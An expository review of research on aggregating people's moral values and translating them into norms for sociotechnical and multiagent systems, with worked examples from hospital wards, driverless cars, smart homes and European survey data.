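Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso argue in *Finding Our Moral Values* (2025) that methods for combining ordinary preferences do not apply directly to values. Voting theory treats each option as a unit, but people who hold a value also judge which actions serve it. Two people may both rank security first, yet one may think gun control serves it and the other gun ownership. Abia Alonso et al. add that social choice theory emphasises formal conditions such as independence, while combining values calls for ethical properties and for criteria that suit the decision at hand.

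The first argument is stronger. The second doesn't remove the difficulty Arrow found, because people who agree on what three values mean may still, as a group, rank them in a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues allows people to interpret values differently, and combines their interpretations in one step and their priorities in another. This can lead to rejecting a rule that everyone supports. Suppose two people are considering a rule that nurses brief each other at the bedside, and score its effect on each value from −1 to 1. The first gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1. She thinks the rule helps privacy (0.5), because it keeps the conversation out of the corridor, but harms safety (−1), because the ward is noisy. The second gives privacy 0.1 and safety 0.9. He thinks the rule harms privacy (−1), because the next bed can hear,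 but helps safety (0.5), because the patient can correct mistakes. Each of them scores the rule at 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, so both are in favour. Averaging their weights and effects separately gives each value a weight of 0.5 and an effect of −0.25, so the rule gets a consensus score of −0.25 and is rejected.

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle called minimal decision divergence that would guard against this. It selects the value system whose decisions are closest to those people's own value systems would produce, rather than the value system closest to everyone's own. They have not yet built such a method, and they expect it to need more data and computing power than a general one. When people interpret a value in opposite ways, the researchers suggest splitting it, for example into personal and public security, or having people discuss its meaning before their values are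 combined. Discussion needs no prior estimate of people's values, but it is vulnerable to groupthink and polarisation.

Their advice on choosing *p* is less convincing. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money, and wealthier residents tend to vote more. About 6.5 per cent of residents voted in Paris in 2023. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest an intermediate *p* to give low-income residents more say. But a higher *p* helps people whose values are far from everyone else's, whether or not they are poor. Increasing the influence *w*ᵢ of under-represented residents would be more direct, as long as *p* is not so high that the weights no longer affect the result.

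### Keeping several value systems

If people fall into groups with different priorities, a single consensus may describe none of them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a program that learns one shared interpretation of the values and a separate set of weights for each group. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats. It occasionally changes the groups at random to avoid getting stuck on a poor division.

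Representativeness, the average share of a person's choices that their group's value system predicts, tends to rise with the number of groups. But conciseness, the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, falls when the program puts people who want much the same thing in different groups.

The data came from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single value system, which put almost all the weight on comfort, predicted 80.7 per cent of choices. Three value systems predicted 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers fell into a group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 into a time group and 38 into a cost group. Business trips made up 23 per cent of the time group, against 9 per cent overall, although the program was not given the purpose of the trips. This suggests that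 the groups reflect real differences between travellers.

The improvement of four percentage points is modest, and people still have to choose the number of groups. The program always used as many groups as it was allowed, and the combined score was best with two, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because two hardly improved the predictions. "Comfort" may also be partly a catch-all. In 28 per cent of cases, one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, and the program could rank either one as more comfortable.

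In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to sequences of decisions and learned a way of behaving for each group. They tested the method only on simulated agents. In the firefighter setting, it predicted about 97 per cent of the agents' preferences, against 92 per cent for an earlier version that did not collect further feedback during learning. It usually found four groups, although the simulation contained five value systems.

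### Agreements that people can refuse

These groups still come from a central program, and nobody in them has agreed to anything. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let each participant set limits on how far an agreement may depart from their own value system. A software agent represents each participant and forms links with agents whose value systems fall within both sides' limits. In each round, it updates its position *x*ᵢ on every value:

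*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + ε Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)) + α(*t*) ∇*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ(*t*))

The second term sums over the agents that an agent is linked to, so it moves the agent towards them. The third term moves the agent back towards its participant's original position, more strongly for values that the participant weights heavily. The step size α shrinks over time, which lets linked agents settle on the same position. An agent drops a link when the other agent moves outside the limits, and it can form new links as positions change. Each group that is still connected at the end has its own agreement.

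Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this to 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many containing only one person. Loosening the limits reduced the number to eight, then three, then one. With eight groups, becoming a major energy supplier ranked first among the six policies in one group's agreement and last in another's. In the European survey, moderate limits produced two groups of countries, one mostly western and the other mostly eastern but including Italy and Portugal. The paper describes the religious group as more favourable to both divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The 2022 country figures show the opposite, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues probably swapped the labels.

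In both data sets, fewer people were far from their agreement when they were divided into several groups than under the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Some of this gain is automatic, because a small group of similar people is easier to represent. The comparison also uses the measure of satisfaction that the new method maximises. The researchers calculated the participants' limits from the distances between value systems and gave everyone the same ones, rather than letting participants choose their own.

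Several agreements are useful when different groups can live under different norms. For example, a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different villages if the groups live apart. But patients and nurses on the same ward need a single briefing rule, even if their values divide them into several groups.

### Negotiating over norms

People who cannot agree on values can still bargain over norms. Each side, or its software agent, proposes a package of norms and accepts a package if it serves that side's values better than no agreement would.

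Suppose a ward has to decide who may open a patient's record and how long a briefing must last. The patients' representatives give 8 points to narrow access and 2 to long briefings, while the staff give 8 to short briefings and 2 to wide access. Meeting halfway on both norms is worth about 5 points to each side, but narrow access with short briefings is worth 8 to each, and neither side has to change its priorities.

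The result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If wide access and short briefings would continue without a deal, the staff already have all 10 of their points and no reason to negotiate. Negotiation also scales poorly and often fails when there are many participants or large differences between them, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues note.

### Weighing the stakeholders' arguments

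The Jiminy advisor is a software component that settles conflicts between stakeholders' norms by comparing the arguments for them. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family's norms require it to alert the parents and, once it has, not to alert the police. The manufacturer's norms forbid reporting customers unless the law requires it, and the law's norms require the house to alert the police.

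The software builds arguments from these norms and works out which ones attack each other. The teenager could counter the case for calling the police by arguing that medical use is legal, but the house has detected that the smoking is recreational. The software looks for the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflicts and can counter every attack from outside. It finds two, one for calling the police and one against.

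The software chooses between them by comparing the values behind each set, using an ordering that puts legality first and responsibility second. Under one rule, a set wins if, for every value behind the other set, it has a value at least as important. This rule favours calling the police, because no value on the family's side ranks as high as legality. A second rule leaves the two sets tied. If responsibility ranked above legality, the first rule would favour the family. Liao and colleagues assume that someone supplies the ordering, so this version still needs a joint ranking of values for the hardest cases.

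*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version with three steps. The advisor first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments, taken together, already settle the matter. If they don't, it combines norms from different stakeholders into new arguments. In the smart home, for example, the law's duty to report could trigger the exception in the manufacturer's norm, which would remove the manufacturer's objection to calling the police. As a last resort, the advisor uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context.

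Liao and colleagues reject majority voting on moral questions. They also do not want to always rank legal considerations above the manufacturer's image, or to give the user's wishes more weight than regulators' guidelines. An advantage of their method over averaging is that the software can explain a decision by listing the arguments that survived and what defeated the others. So far, only formal results and worked examples support the method. The software may also have to decide too quickly to consult stakeholders, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out, so they have to anticipate the sensitive situations and write norms for them in advance.

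## How does a value become a norm, and who has to follow it?

After a ward's staff and patients agree to put privacy first, someone still has to work out what rules privacy requires on that ward and decide who must follow them. Philosophers of technology have written mostly about the first task, and multiagent researchers mostly about the second.

### From values to design requirements

In 2013 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Van de Poel (2024) explains in *Design for values* that designers can build the hierarchy from the top down or from the bottom up. Working down, which he calls specification, they translate a value into norms for the context at hand, and then those norms into requirements exact enough to build from. Working up, they ask what purpose a requirement serves,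 which can reveal norms and values that nobody had put into words.

One of his examples is housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and the norms that serve it are that hens should have enough living space and nests for laying. The space norm leads to requirements such as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area. These requirements are there for the sake of living space, which is there for the sake of welfare. The figures appear in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture he gave.

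"For the sake of" differs slightly from "because", which can run in both directions. Hens should have space because their welfare matters, but one can also say that their welfare matters partly because they ought to have space. "For the sake of" runs in only one direction here, since nobody wants welfare for the sake of a 40-centimetre ceiling.

Van de Poel holds that an adequate norm must be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value. Providing hens with nests is an appropriate response to the value of animal welfare but not a sufficient one, since a hen with a nest may still have no room to turn around. A requirement must then be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve that aim.

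These criteria are specific enough to argue about, but they don't settle the argument. For example, 450 square centimetres is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and many people would say this is too little space. The European Union's 1999 directive on laying hens banned conventional battery cages but still allowed "enriched" ones, according to Eurogroup for Animals' *Optimising Laying Hens Welfare* (2021). Some member states have since introduced or announced bans on cages. A cage can therefore meet one specification of animal welfare and be illegal under another.

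Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it. The hierarchy helps people who have already decided what to build.

### Why nobody can deduce a norm from a value

The Delft article quotes an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in which two ways of protecting privacy lead to conflicting defaults for a hospital's record system. Designers might let only specific, authorised staff see each field of a record. A critic who understands privacy as control over information about oneself might instead give access to the patient alone by default.

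The two sides already disagree about what privacy is before they consider any norm. The article therefore proposes a fourth level in the hierarchy, between values and norms, for the chosen conception of the value. Van de Poel, who discusses this step at length in his later work, shows how the choice changes the design of a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need a way to choose who sees what and to change their minds. If it means that information should flow only where people find it appropriate, such as from patient to doctor but not from patient to employer, someone first has to find out what people expect and then build those expectations into the app.

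Even people who share a conception of a value need further premises to derive a norm from it. To get from "privacy means control" to "only the patient has access by default", they must also assume that a patient lacks control unless access starts out closed, and that the protection is worth the delay when a patient arrives unconscious. Software can help compare how well candidate norms promote a value, but someone has to write those norms first.

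Requirements that look harmless can contain such premises. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* starts from the value of autonomy and the norm that a system should not steer its users' decisions. One of its requirements is to show the pros and cons of each option, but whoever chooses those pros and cons has many opportunities to steer the decision.

### Recording the judgement so that people can dispute it

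Every step adds a judgement, and other people need to be able to find it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) uses a form for this. Its example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. The entry on the patient's consent records the source (health and data-protection regulations and medical ethics), the principle (autonomy), and the proxy, the concrete thing that stands in for the principle (consent). A patient's advocate could accept the principle but dispute the proxy, arguing that a frightened patient who agrees to everything has consented without exercising much autonomy.

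The form also records the rule in English and in logic. In English, the system may monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. The formula is

∀*s* ∈ Sensors: (consent = full ∧ *s* ∉ AuthorisedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(*s*)

The formula forbids monitoring with an unauthorised sensor only when the patient has given full consent. On its own, it forbids nothing when consent is partial, which is when patients most need the protection. Other parts of the model deal with partial consent, so the system as a whole may behave properly. But the formula is still narrower than the English rule, and a reader can notice this only because the form shows both.

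Silva Junior and colleagues then automatically translate the entries into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless", which doctors and lawyers can read and a program can check for conflicts. In the example, the program found that if a patient switched to partial consent during outdoor monitoring, one rule would stop the monitoring and another would require it to continue. Designers can trace the two rules to their goals, respecting consent and detecting emergencies, and ask the stakeholders which should take priority. The only evidence so far is this case study, which shows that the method is feasible.

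*HM-Req* (2026) attaches values from Schwartz's list to each requirement for monitoring people and calculates a score for potential conflicts between them. Practitioners in an exploratory survey and an expert interview found the approach useful, but this does not show that a high score corresponds to the conflicts that matter.

A written hierarchy also helps people see what they disagree about. Van de Poel distinguishes disputes over whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means and how to specify it. The last kind is often the easiest to resolve, because designers can look for another adequate specification. For example, if passers-by can overhear the nurses' briefing, and safety requires a briefing before departure while privacy requires one out of earshot, a side room satisfies both. People can agree on the side room even if they disagree about whether safety or privacy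 matters more.

### Norms with two parties

"A hen should have enough living space" leaves open who must provide the space. It could be the farmer who buys the cages or the company that makes them. Van de Poel's norms can describe a property of a product, whereas a norm in a sociotechnical system has to bind someone.

Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, therefore writes each norm as a relation between two parties. It has a subject, an object, an organisation in which it holds, a condition and a content. The hospital's briefing rule would be:

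Commitment(sending nurse, receiving nurse, hospital, patient is about to leave, briefing has taken place)

The sending nurse is the subject of the norm and has the duty to give the briefing. The receiving nurse is the object and has a claim to it. The norm exists to protect the patient, but he is not a party to it, so he has no claim under it if the briefing never happens. To give him a claim, the hospital needs a second norm with him as the object.

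Singh's four main kinds of norm differ in what they let or make the subject do:

| Kind | Meaning | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The subject will bring about the content if the condition holds | The condition holds but the content never comes about |
| Authorisation | The object permits the subject to bring about the content if the condition holds | The subject brings about the content without the condition |
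| Prohibition | The object forbids the subject to bring about the content if the condition holds | The subject brings about the content while the condition holds |
| Power | The subject can change the norms between parties by declaring the change | The subject makes a valid declaration but the change fails |

He adds sanctions as a fifth kind, for what may follow a breach.

Having the power to do something is different from being authorised to do it. In Singh's example, a system administrator can admit new members by creating accounts, but she may not do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates an account anyway, the newcomer still becomes a member, at least until someone revokes the account.

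The distinction goes back to the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who separated several meanings of the word "right". *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (Singh, 2025) lists them in pairs, such as claim and duty, or power and liability. The pairs are useful for checking a design because every advantage for one party puts some burden on another. A norm that grants a privilege is incomplete until its designer knows who carries the burden.

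Even Singh's group has changed its mind about who can violate an authorisation. The definition above treats an authorisation as a limit on the subject, who violates it by going beyond what the object permitted. *Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) treats it as a promise by the object to make sure that nothing blocks the subject, so the object is the one who can violate it. Under this definition, if a hospital authorises a doctor to read a record once the patient has consented, and the software still refuses her access after the patient consents, the hospital has violated the norm.

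### From stakeholders to roles

Norms apply to roles rather than to particular people because the people in those roles change. Singh developed his model for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $400 million network of ocean instruments planned to run for thirty years. Few of its first users or computers would remain at the end, but it would still have instrument owners and people who borrow from them.

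A designer defines a role by grouping the stakeholders who have the same relationship to everyone else and listing what comes with their position. Singh divides this list into qualifications, privileges and liabilities. In one of his examples, an organisation runs continuing education for teachers, and only a qualified and currently employed teacher may become an educator there. In another, an educator at a summer camp may use the camp's data and can admit students as pupils, but has to answer their requests for help. Someone who takes a role can also negotiate extra terms with particular people, such as a promise not to reboot a borrowed instrument.

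### The driverless cars in full

Chopra and Singh apply these ideas to their hypothetical transport system. Each of their norms is listed below with the party who bears its burden and the party who benefits directly. For an authorisation or a power, the burden is having to accept what the other party does.

| Value | Norm | Who bears it | Who has the claim or privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Authorisation to apply updates that improve safety and performance | Owner | Manufacturer |
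| Well-being | Commitment to apply all mandated updates | Manufacturer | Owner |
| Well-being | Power to mandate updates | Owner | Regulatory agency |
| Speed and safety | Commitment to provide current directions and road conditions | Road authorities | Owner |
| Speed and safety | Commitment to keep roads and information systems up to standard | Road authorities | All other stakeholders |
| Safety of people and property | Prohibition on operating a car that is not certified roadworthy | Owner | Regulatory agency |
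| Safety of people and property | Commitment to install a device that disables a car after an hour's use without certification | Manufacturer | Regulatory agency |
| Safety of people and property | Power to override the device by declaring an emergency | Regulatory agency | Owner |
| Privacy | Authorisation to record operational information | Owner | Manufacturer |
| Privacy | Prohibition on sharing that information with third parties without consent | Manufacturer | Owner |
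| Safety | Commitment to monitor, investigate and document incidents | Regulatory agency | Public |

Chopra and Singh offer these norms as examples rather than a complete design, which would have to fill gaps such as the one in how updates are handled. The agency has power over the owner, and the manufacturer owes its work to the owner. So if the manufacturer ignores a mandated update, the owner has a complaint under these norms, but the agency does not.

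The owner also permits only updates for safety and performance. If the agency mandated an update to reduce noise, the manufacturer would have a duty to install it but no permission. Singh's method checks for a closely related fault, a norm that prohibits a party from keeping a commitment.

The override also has a gap, because the owner only has to declare an emergency for the power to work, and nothing in the list forbids a false declaration. In Singh's formal language, a power without its own authorisation automatically receives an unconditional one, so a designer who forgot about false declarations would permit them.

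Passengers fare worst under these norms. Chopra and Singh include passengers' comfort, well-being and privacy among the values, but passengers have a claim only in the norm about maintaining roads. The privacy norms apply between the owner and the manufacturer, and the sharing rule does not specify whose consent is required. If the owner's consent is enough, a taxi company could agree to share information about journeys that its passengers want to keep private. Adding a passenger role, with a prohibition on the manufacturer that only the passenger can waive, would give passengers a privacy claim of their own.

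### Who should carry a duty?

A duty is useless if its bearer cannot perform it. The manufacturer has the duty to apply updates because it can change the software and most owners cannot. The bearer also needs to know when to act. Chopra and Singh point out that failed sensors might prevent the agency from monitoring incidents in bad weather. The agency would then lack information it needs to meet its commitment to the public. One remedy would be to have manufacturers report incidents to the agency.

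The choice of who is owed the duty also matters. Singh requires anyone who applies a sanction to have the power and authorisation to do it. An individual who borrows an ocean instrument can do little to a careless laboratory, but she can complain to the organisation they both belong to, which can expel the laboratory. If the party owed the duty can't enforce it and has nobody to complain to, compliance depends on the other party's goodwill.

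Chopra, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2014), in *Protos*, give a procedure for assigning duties. It begins with what each stakeholder needs. At each step, a stakeholder can break a need into smaller ones, obtain a commitment from someone else to meet it, or take on the job, which the paper calls accepting the onus. The procedure ends when no needs remain. The aim is a set of commitments *S* for which

*A*, *E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

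Here *R* is the stakeholders' requirements, *A* is a list of recorded assumptions, *E* is the assumption that everyone keeps their commitments, and ⊢ means the left side guarantees the right.

In the car insurance example, the car owner wants to be prepared for an accident, the insurer wants to sell policies and the mechanic wants to be paid. After several steps, the mechanic has committed to fix the car if the insurer pays, and the insurer has committed to pay if the mechanic fixes the car. If each waits for the other, the car is never fixed, but neither has violated a commitment. The procedure avoids this by having the mechanic accept the onus for the repair, but it records this onus as an assumption. The guarantee therefore depends on the mechanic doing something he does not unconditionally owe anyone.

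Chopra and colleagues tried the procedure on a description of the London ambulance service. Eight doctoral students each represented one stakeholder and together produced a complete set of commitments. The call taker commits to recording an incident once the caller has given the details, and to reporting it to the resource allocator. The allocator commits to assigning an ambulance once the report arrives. The radio operator commits to sending instructions once an ambulance is assigned, and the crew commits to reaching the caller once they have the instructions.

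If the radio operator forgets to send the instructions, the crew have broken no commitment, because the condition for theirs was never met. The operator has broken a commitment, but it was made to the crew, so the caller, who is still waiting, has no claim against anyone. A direct commitment from the ambulance service to the caller would give the caller a claim against the service. Singh's model allows this because an organisation can be a party to a norm.

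The session shows that newcomers can use the procedure, at least when they cooperate. Chopra and colleagues expect real stakeholders to be more aggressive, and some designs to fail as a result. The procedure also cannot resolve a real conflict of needs. If the car owner wants to keep her personal data private and the insurer needs it to issue a policy, the procedure can only record that it cannot meet both needs.

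### When to build a rule in

Some designers would turn as many values as possible into software. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), for example, begins by translating values into measurable indicators and enforceable constraints. The multiagent researchers are more selective. Chopra and colleagues consider an insurer who must approve any car part over $500. Software could block the order until it is approved, but then an urgent repair has to wait if the person who approves parts is on holiday. If the rule is a commitment instead, the mechanic can order the part without approval and risk having to pay for it.

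People forget steps that a machine would not. Kafalı and colleagues cite a 2010 breach that exposed more than 300,000 patient records because someone had not erased a photocopier's memory. They describe patterns for moving a rule from people to software or back. To "mechanize" a rule, a hospital might install a program that clears the memory of shared computers and forbid staff to remove it. To "normify" one, it might extend the automatic logout from 15 minutes to two hours, which reduces the temptation to share passwords, and have doctors commit to logging out when they leave. Both patterns still leave someone with a norm to follow. Kafalı and colleagues assume that building a rule into software costs more but carries less risk than relying on people.

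Kafalı and colleagues tested the patterns with 32 graduate students, who wrote norms for healthcare and security scenarios. Students given a guide to the patterns found 65 per cent of the norms in the researchers' model answers and took 63 minutes on average. The others found 62 per cent and took 58 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the guide did significantly help students with little relevant experience. Both groups missed over a third of the norms in the model answers, which suggests that writing norms is hard even when the requirements are written down.

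A simulation compared ways of controlling patient information in a community of 100 residents with one hospital and repeated outbreaks of disease. One design relied on norms alone, and another built every rule into software. A mixed design used software to stop doctors from publishing records online, but left sharing with outside doctors and families to norms. The mixed design averaged 0.19 unauthorised disclosures, against 0.97 for norms alone, a statistically significant difference. About 59 residents survived under the mixed design, 57 under norms alone and 34 under software alone, but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

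Software alone did poorly largely because the simulation assumes it is unavailable 10 or 30 per cent of the time, sometimes while a doctor is treating a critically ill patient. A more reliable system would do better. Still, the simulation suggests considering what happens when a built-in rule fails. A failed block on publishing may let someone leak a record, but a patient may die if the software that lets doctors share information fails.

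The low number of disclosures also depends on the block working. Kafalı and colleagues themselves say that once doctors can read a record, no technical mechanism can prevent them from disclosing it. Software can disable copying and downloading, but a doctor can still photograph the screen.

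## How can norms be chosen by the values they promote?

People who write norms to serve their values often end up with more norms than they can adopt. Some contradict each other, some overlap, and many help one value at the expense of another. A ward could sort ten proposals in a meeting, but Parlement et Citoyens, a website where French citizens take part in lawmaking, had collected 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) suggests using software to help choose among proposed norms.

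*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's later method, which takes a list of candidate norms and a value system. It scores each norm by how well it serves the values, then picks the set of compatible norms with the highest total score.

### From judging actions to scoring norms

The 2018 version required a decision-maker to state directly how much each norm promotes each value. The 2023 version derives this from judgements about actions. Each value has two value judgement functions. For an action *a*, *d*(*a*) is how praiseworthy it is to do *a*, and *s*(*a*) is how praiseworthy it is to skip *a*. Each ranges from −1 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy), and they can't both be positive or both be negative.

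Two numbers are needed because some actions are admirable without being duties. Picking up a stranger's litter is praiseworthy, but most people would not blame someone for walking past it.

The norm promotion function then gives the degree to which a norm promotes the value, or demotes it if the result is negative:

- obligation to do *a*: (*d* − *s*) / 2
- prohibition on doing *a*: (*s* − *d*) / 2
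- permission to do *a*: ε (*d* − *s*) / 2

The decision-maker sets ε between 0, where permissions count for nothing, and 1, where they count as much as obligations.

Serramia and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which agents walk between two points and find litter in their way. An agent can carry the litter to a bin or kick it aside, which is quick but may block or hurt someone else. The values are civility and timeliness, and civility ranks higher. To turn a ranking into weights, they give the lowest value a weight of 1 and each higher value one more than the sum of the weights below it, so timeliness gets 1 and civility gets 2.

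| Candidate norm | Civility (*d*, *s*) | Timeliness (*d*, *s*) | Promotes civility | Promotes timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in one's way | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Must clean up all litter in sight | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| May kick litter aside | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1 |

The obligation to clean up litter in one's way scores highest. Cleaning up everything in sight does slightly more for civility but takes too much time.

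This result depends on the weights, which the ranking alone does not determine. If civility had a weight of 1.1, all three norms would score below zero and the best choice would be to adopt none. With a weight of 6, the obligation to clean up everything would win by 2.0 to 1.9. Civility ranks above timeliness in all these cases. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal way to convert a ranking into weights. The 2018 version used random numbers to break ties between equally preferred values, so two runs on the same data could recommend different norms.

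The promotion function also can't represent the view that a good deed should stay voluntary. In the ethics literature the paper draws on, an obligation promotes a value if the action is good to do and bad to skip. Walking past litter is neutral for civility, so by that test civility supports permitting people to clean it up, not requiring them to. But the function scores a permission by multiplying the corresponding obligation's score by ε, so when that score is positive, the permission can never score higher than the obligation.

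### Choosing norms that fit together

A norm system is any set of the candidate norms. It is sound if no two of its norms are incompatible or redundant. Permission to kick litter aside is incompatible with an obligation to clean it up. The obligation to clean up all litter in sight makes the obligation to clean up litter in one's way redundant. In the game, a sound norm system can therefore contain only one of the three norms.

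Serramia and colleagues find the best sound norm system with a binary integer program, an optimisation problem in which each variable is either 0 or 1. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the system includes norm *i* and 0 if it does not. The program is:

maximise Σᵢ score(*i*) · *x*ᵢ

subject to *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 for every incompatible or redundant pair

For the game, this means maximising 0.3*x*₁ + 0*x*₂ − *x*₃ with at most one variable equal to 1. The solution is *x*₁ = 1, which selects the obligation to clean up litter in one's way.

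*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) introduced an earlier form of this problem and proved that it is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. But in the 2018 tests, which also took the cost of norms into account, a standard solver on an ordinary computer needed only about 7 seconds for the hardest cases with 1,000 norms and less than five minutes for those with 5,000.

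Preparing the input takes far more work. For the 1,411 French proposals and ten values, someone using the 2018 version would have to supply 14,110 degrees of promotion, one for each proposal and value. They would also have to work out which of almost a million pairs of proposals conflict or overlap.

Mistakes in that second task lead to contradictory norm systems. In an airport border example from the 2017 and 2018 papers, one norm lets all passengers cross without doing anything else, and another obliges local passengers to fill in a form. The example does not mark the two norms as incompatible, so both papers list them together as a solution. A 2020 version of the example marks the conflict.

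Adding up scores also assumes that each norm contributes independently of the others. On a hospital ward, a rule that nurses must brief each other in the side room and a rule that keeps the side room free are worth more together than separately. The program cannot represent this unless someone combines the two rules into a single candidate.

### Adoption and divorce in three countries

Serramia and colleagues tried the method on data from the 2017 European Values Study for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. The candidate norms permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. The values are religion and permissiveness.

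The researchers weighted religion by the share of respondents who called it important and permissiveness by the share who did not. Lera-Leri and colleagues had done the same for 34 countries.

The researchers used the religious respondents' average answers as the value judgements for religion, and the other respondents' average answers as those for permissiveness. For adoption, respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. For divorce, they chose a number from 1 (never justified) to 10 (always justified). The researchers rescaled both sets of answers to run from −1 to 1.

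The survey had no questions about skipping these actions, so they assumed that *s* = −*d*. They also set ε to 1. With these choices, the degree to which a permission promotes a value is simply the group's average answer. For adoption in Sweden, the score for permission is

0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56

The corresponding prohibition scores −0.56. The full results for the permissions are:

| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
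|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, religious respondents | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, other respondents | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| **Score for permitting adoption** | **0.56** | **−0.62** | **0.07** |
| Divorce, religious respondents | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, other respondents | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
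| **Score for permitting divorce** | **0.70** | **−0.29** | **0.25** |

The method recommends permitting both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania. The Czech result on adoption is close. Its score of 0.07 corresponds to an average answer of about 2.9 on a scale where 1 is strong agreement and 3 is the midpoint. If the average had been 0.15 points further towards disagreement, the method would have recommended a ban.

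The researchers left norms that oblige people to adopt or divorce off the list because such norms seemed unreasonable. The method itself would not have ruled them out. With ε at 1, an obligation to divorce would have scored 0.70 in Sweden, the same as permission to divorce.

### What the survey scores measure

The values hardly affect the recommendations in this example. Each score weights the groups' average answers by their shares of the respondents, so it equals the average answer of all respondents, apart from small differences due to missing answers. Dividing people by age or height instead of religion would have produced the same scores. A policymaker could have reached the same recommendations by checking whether the average answer to each question was above or below the midpoint.

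The two groups' answers also probably do not represent two values. Religious people have other values too, which may affect their opinion of divorce as much as religion does. In Albania, the respondents who did not consider religion important also opposed adoption and divorce on average, so under this method permissiveness counts as a reason to prohibit both. Serramia and colleagues conclude that countries interpret the same values differently. A simpler explanation is that the numbers describe the opinions of two groups. Serramia and colleagues do say that they chose these values and assumptions only to illustrate the method.

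The questions don't quite match the norms either. People can doubt that homosexual couples are equally good parents without wanting to ban them from adopting. The mismatch is worse for divorce. The Albanian score corresponds to an average answer of about 4.2 out of 10, which suggests that many respondents thought divorce was seldom justified. But the candidate norm concerns divorces that are justified, and someone who thinks these are rare may still want the law to allow them.

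Same-sex couples who want to adopt affect the result only if they are in the sample, and even then each of them counts only as much as a respondent whom the rule will never affect. The children they might adopt do not count. The designers could add a value such as equal treatment, but its weight would also depend on how many respondents supported it. Whether a majority's values can justify banning these couples from adopting is a separate moral question.

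### Ranking norms without numerical judgements

Serramia and colleagues describe their 2023 approach as inherently utilitarian and concede that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. They add that critics would object to judging norms only by how far they promote or demote values. Three of the researchers, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, had already proposed a method that requires fewer numbers in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). The decision-maker only has to rank the values and state which values each norm promotes.

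In their version of the airport example, one candidate norm lets everyone cross the border freely, which promotes free movement. Six others promote safety. Of these, one requires travellers to show an identity card, one to show a passport and one to pass a security check. The other three require a customs form, one from everyone, one from foreigners and one from locals. Free crossing is incompatible with all six. The identity card and passport norms are interchangeable, so a sound norm system can include only one of them.

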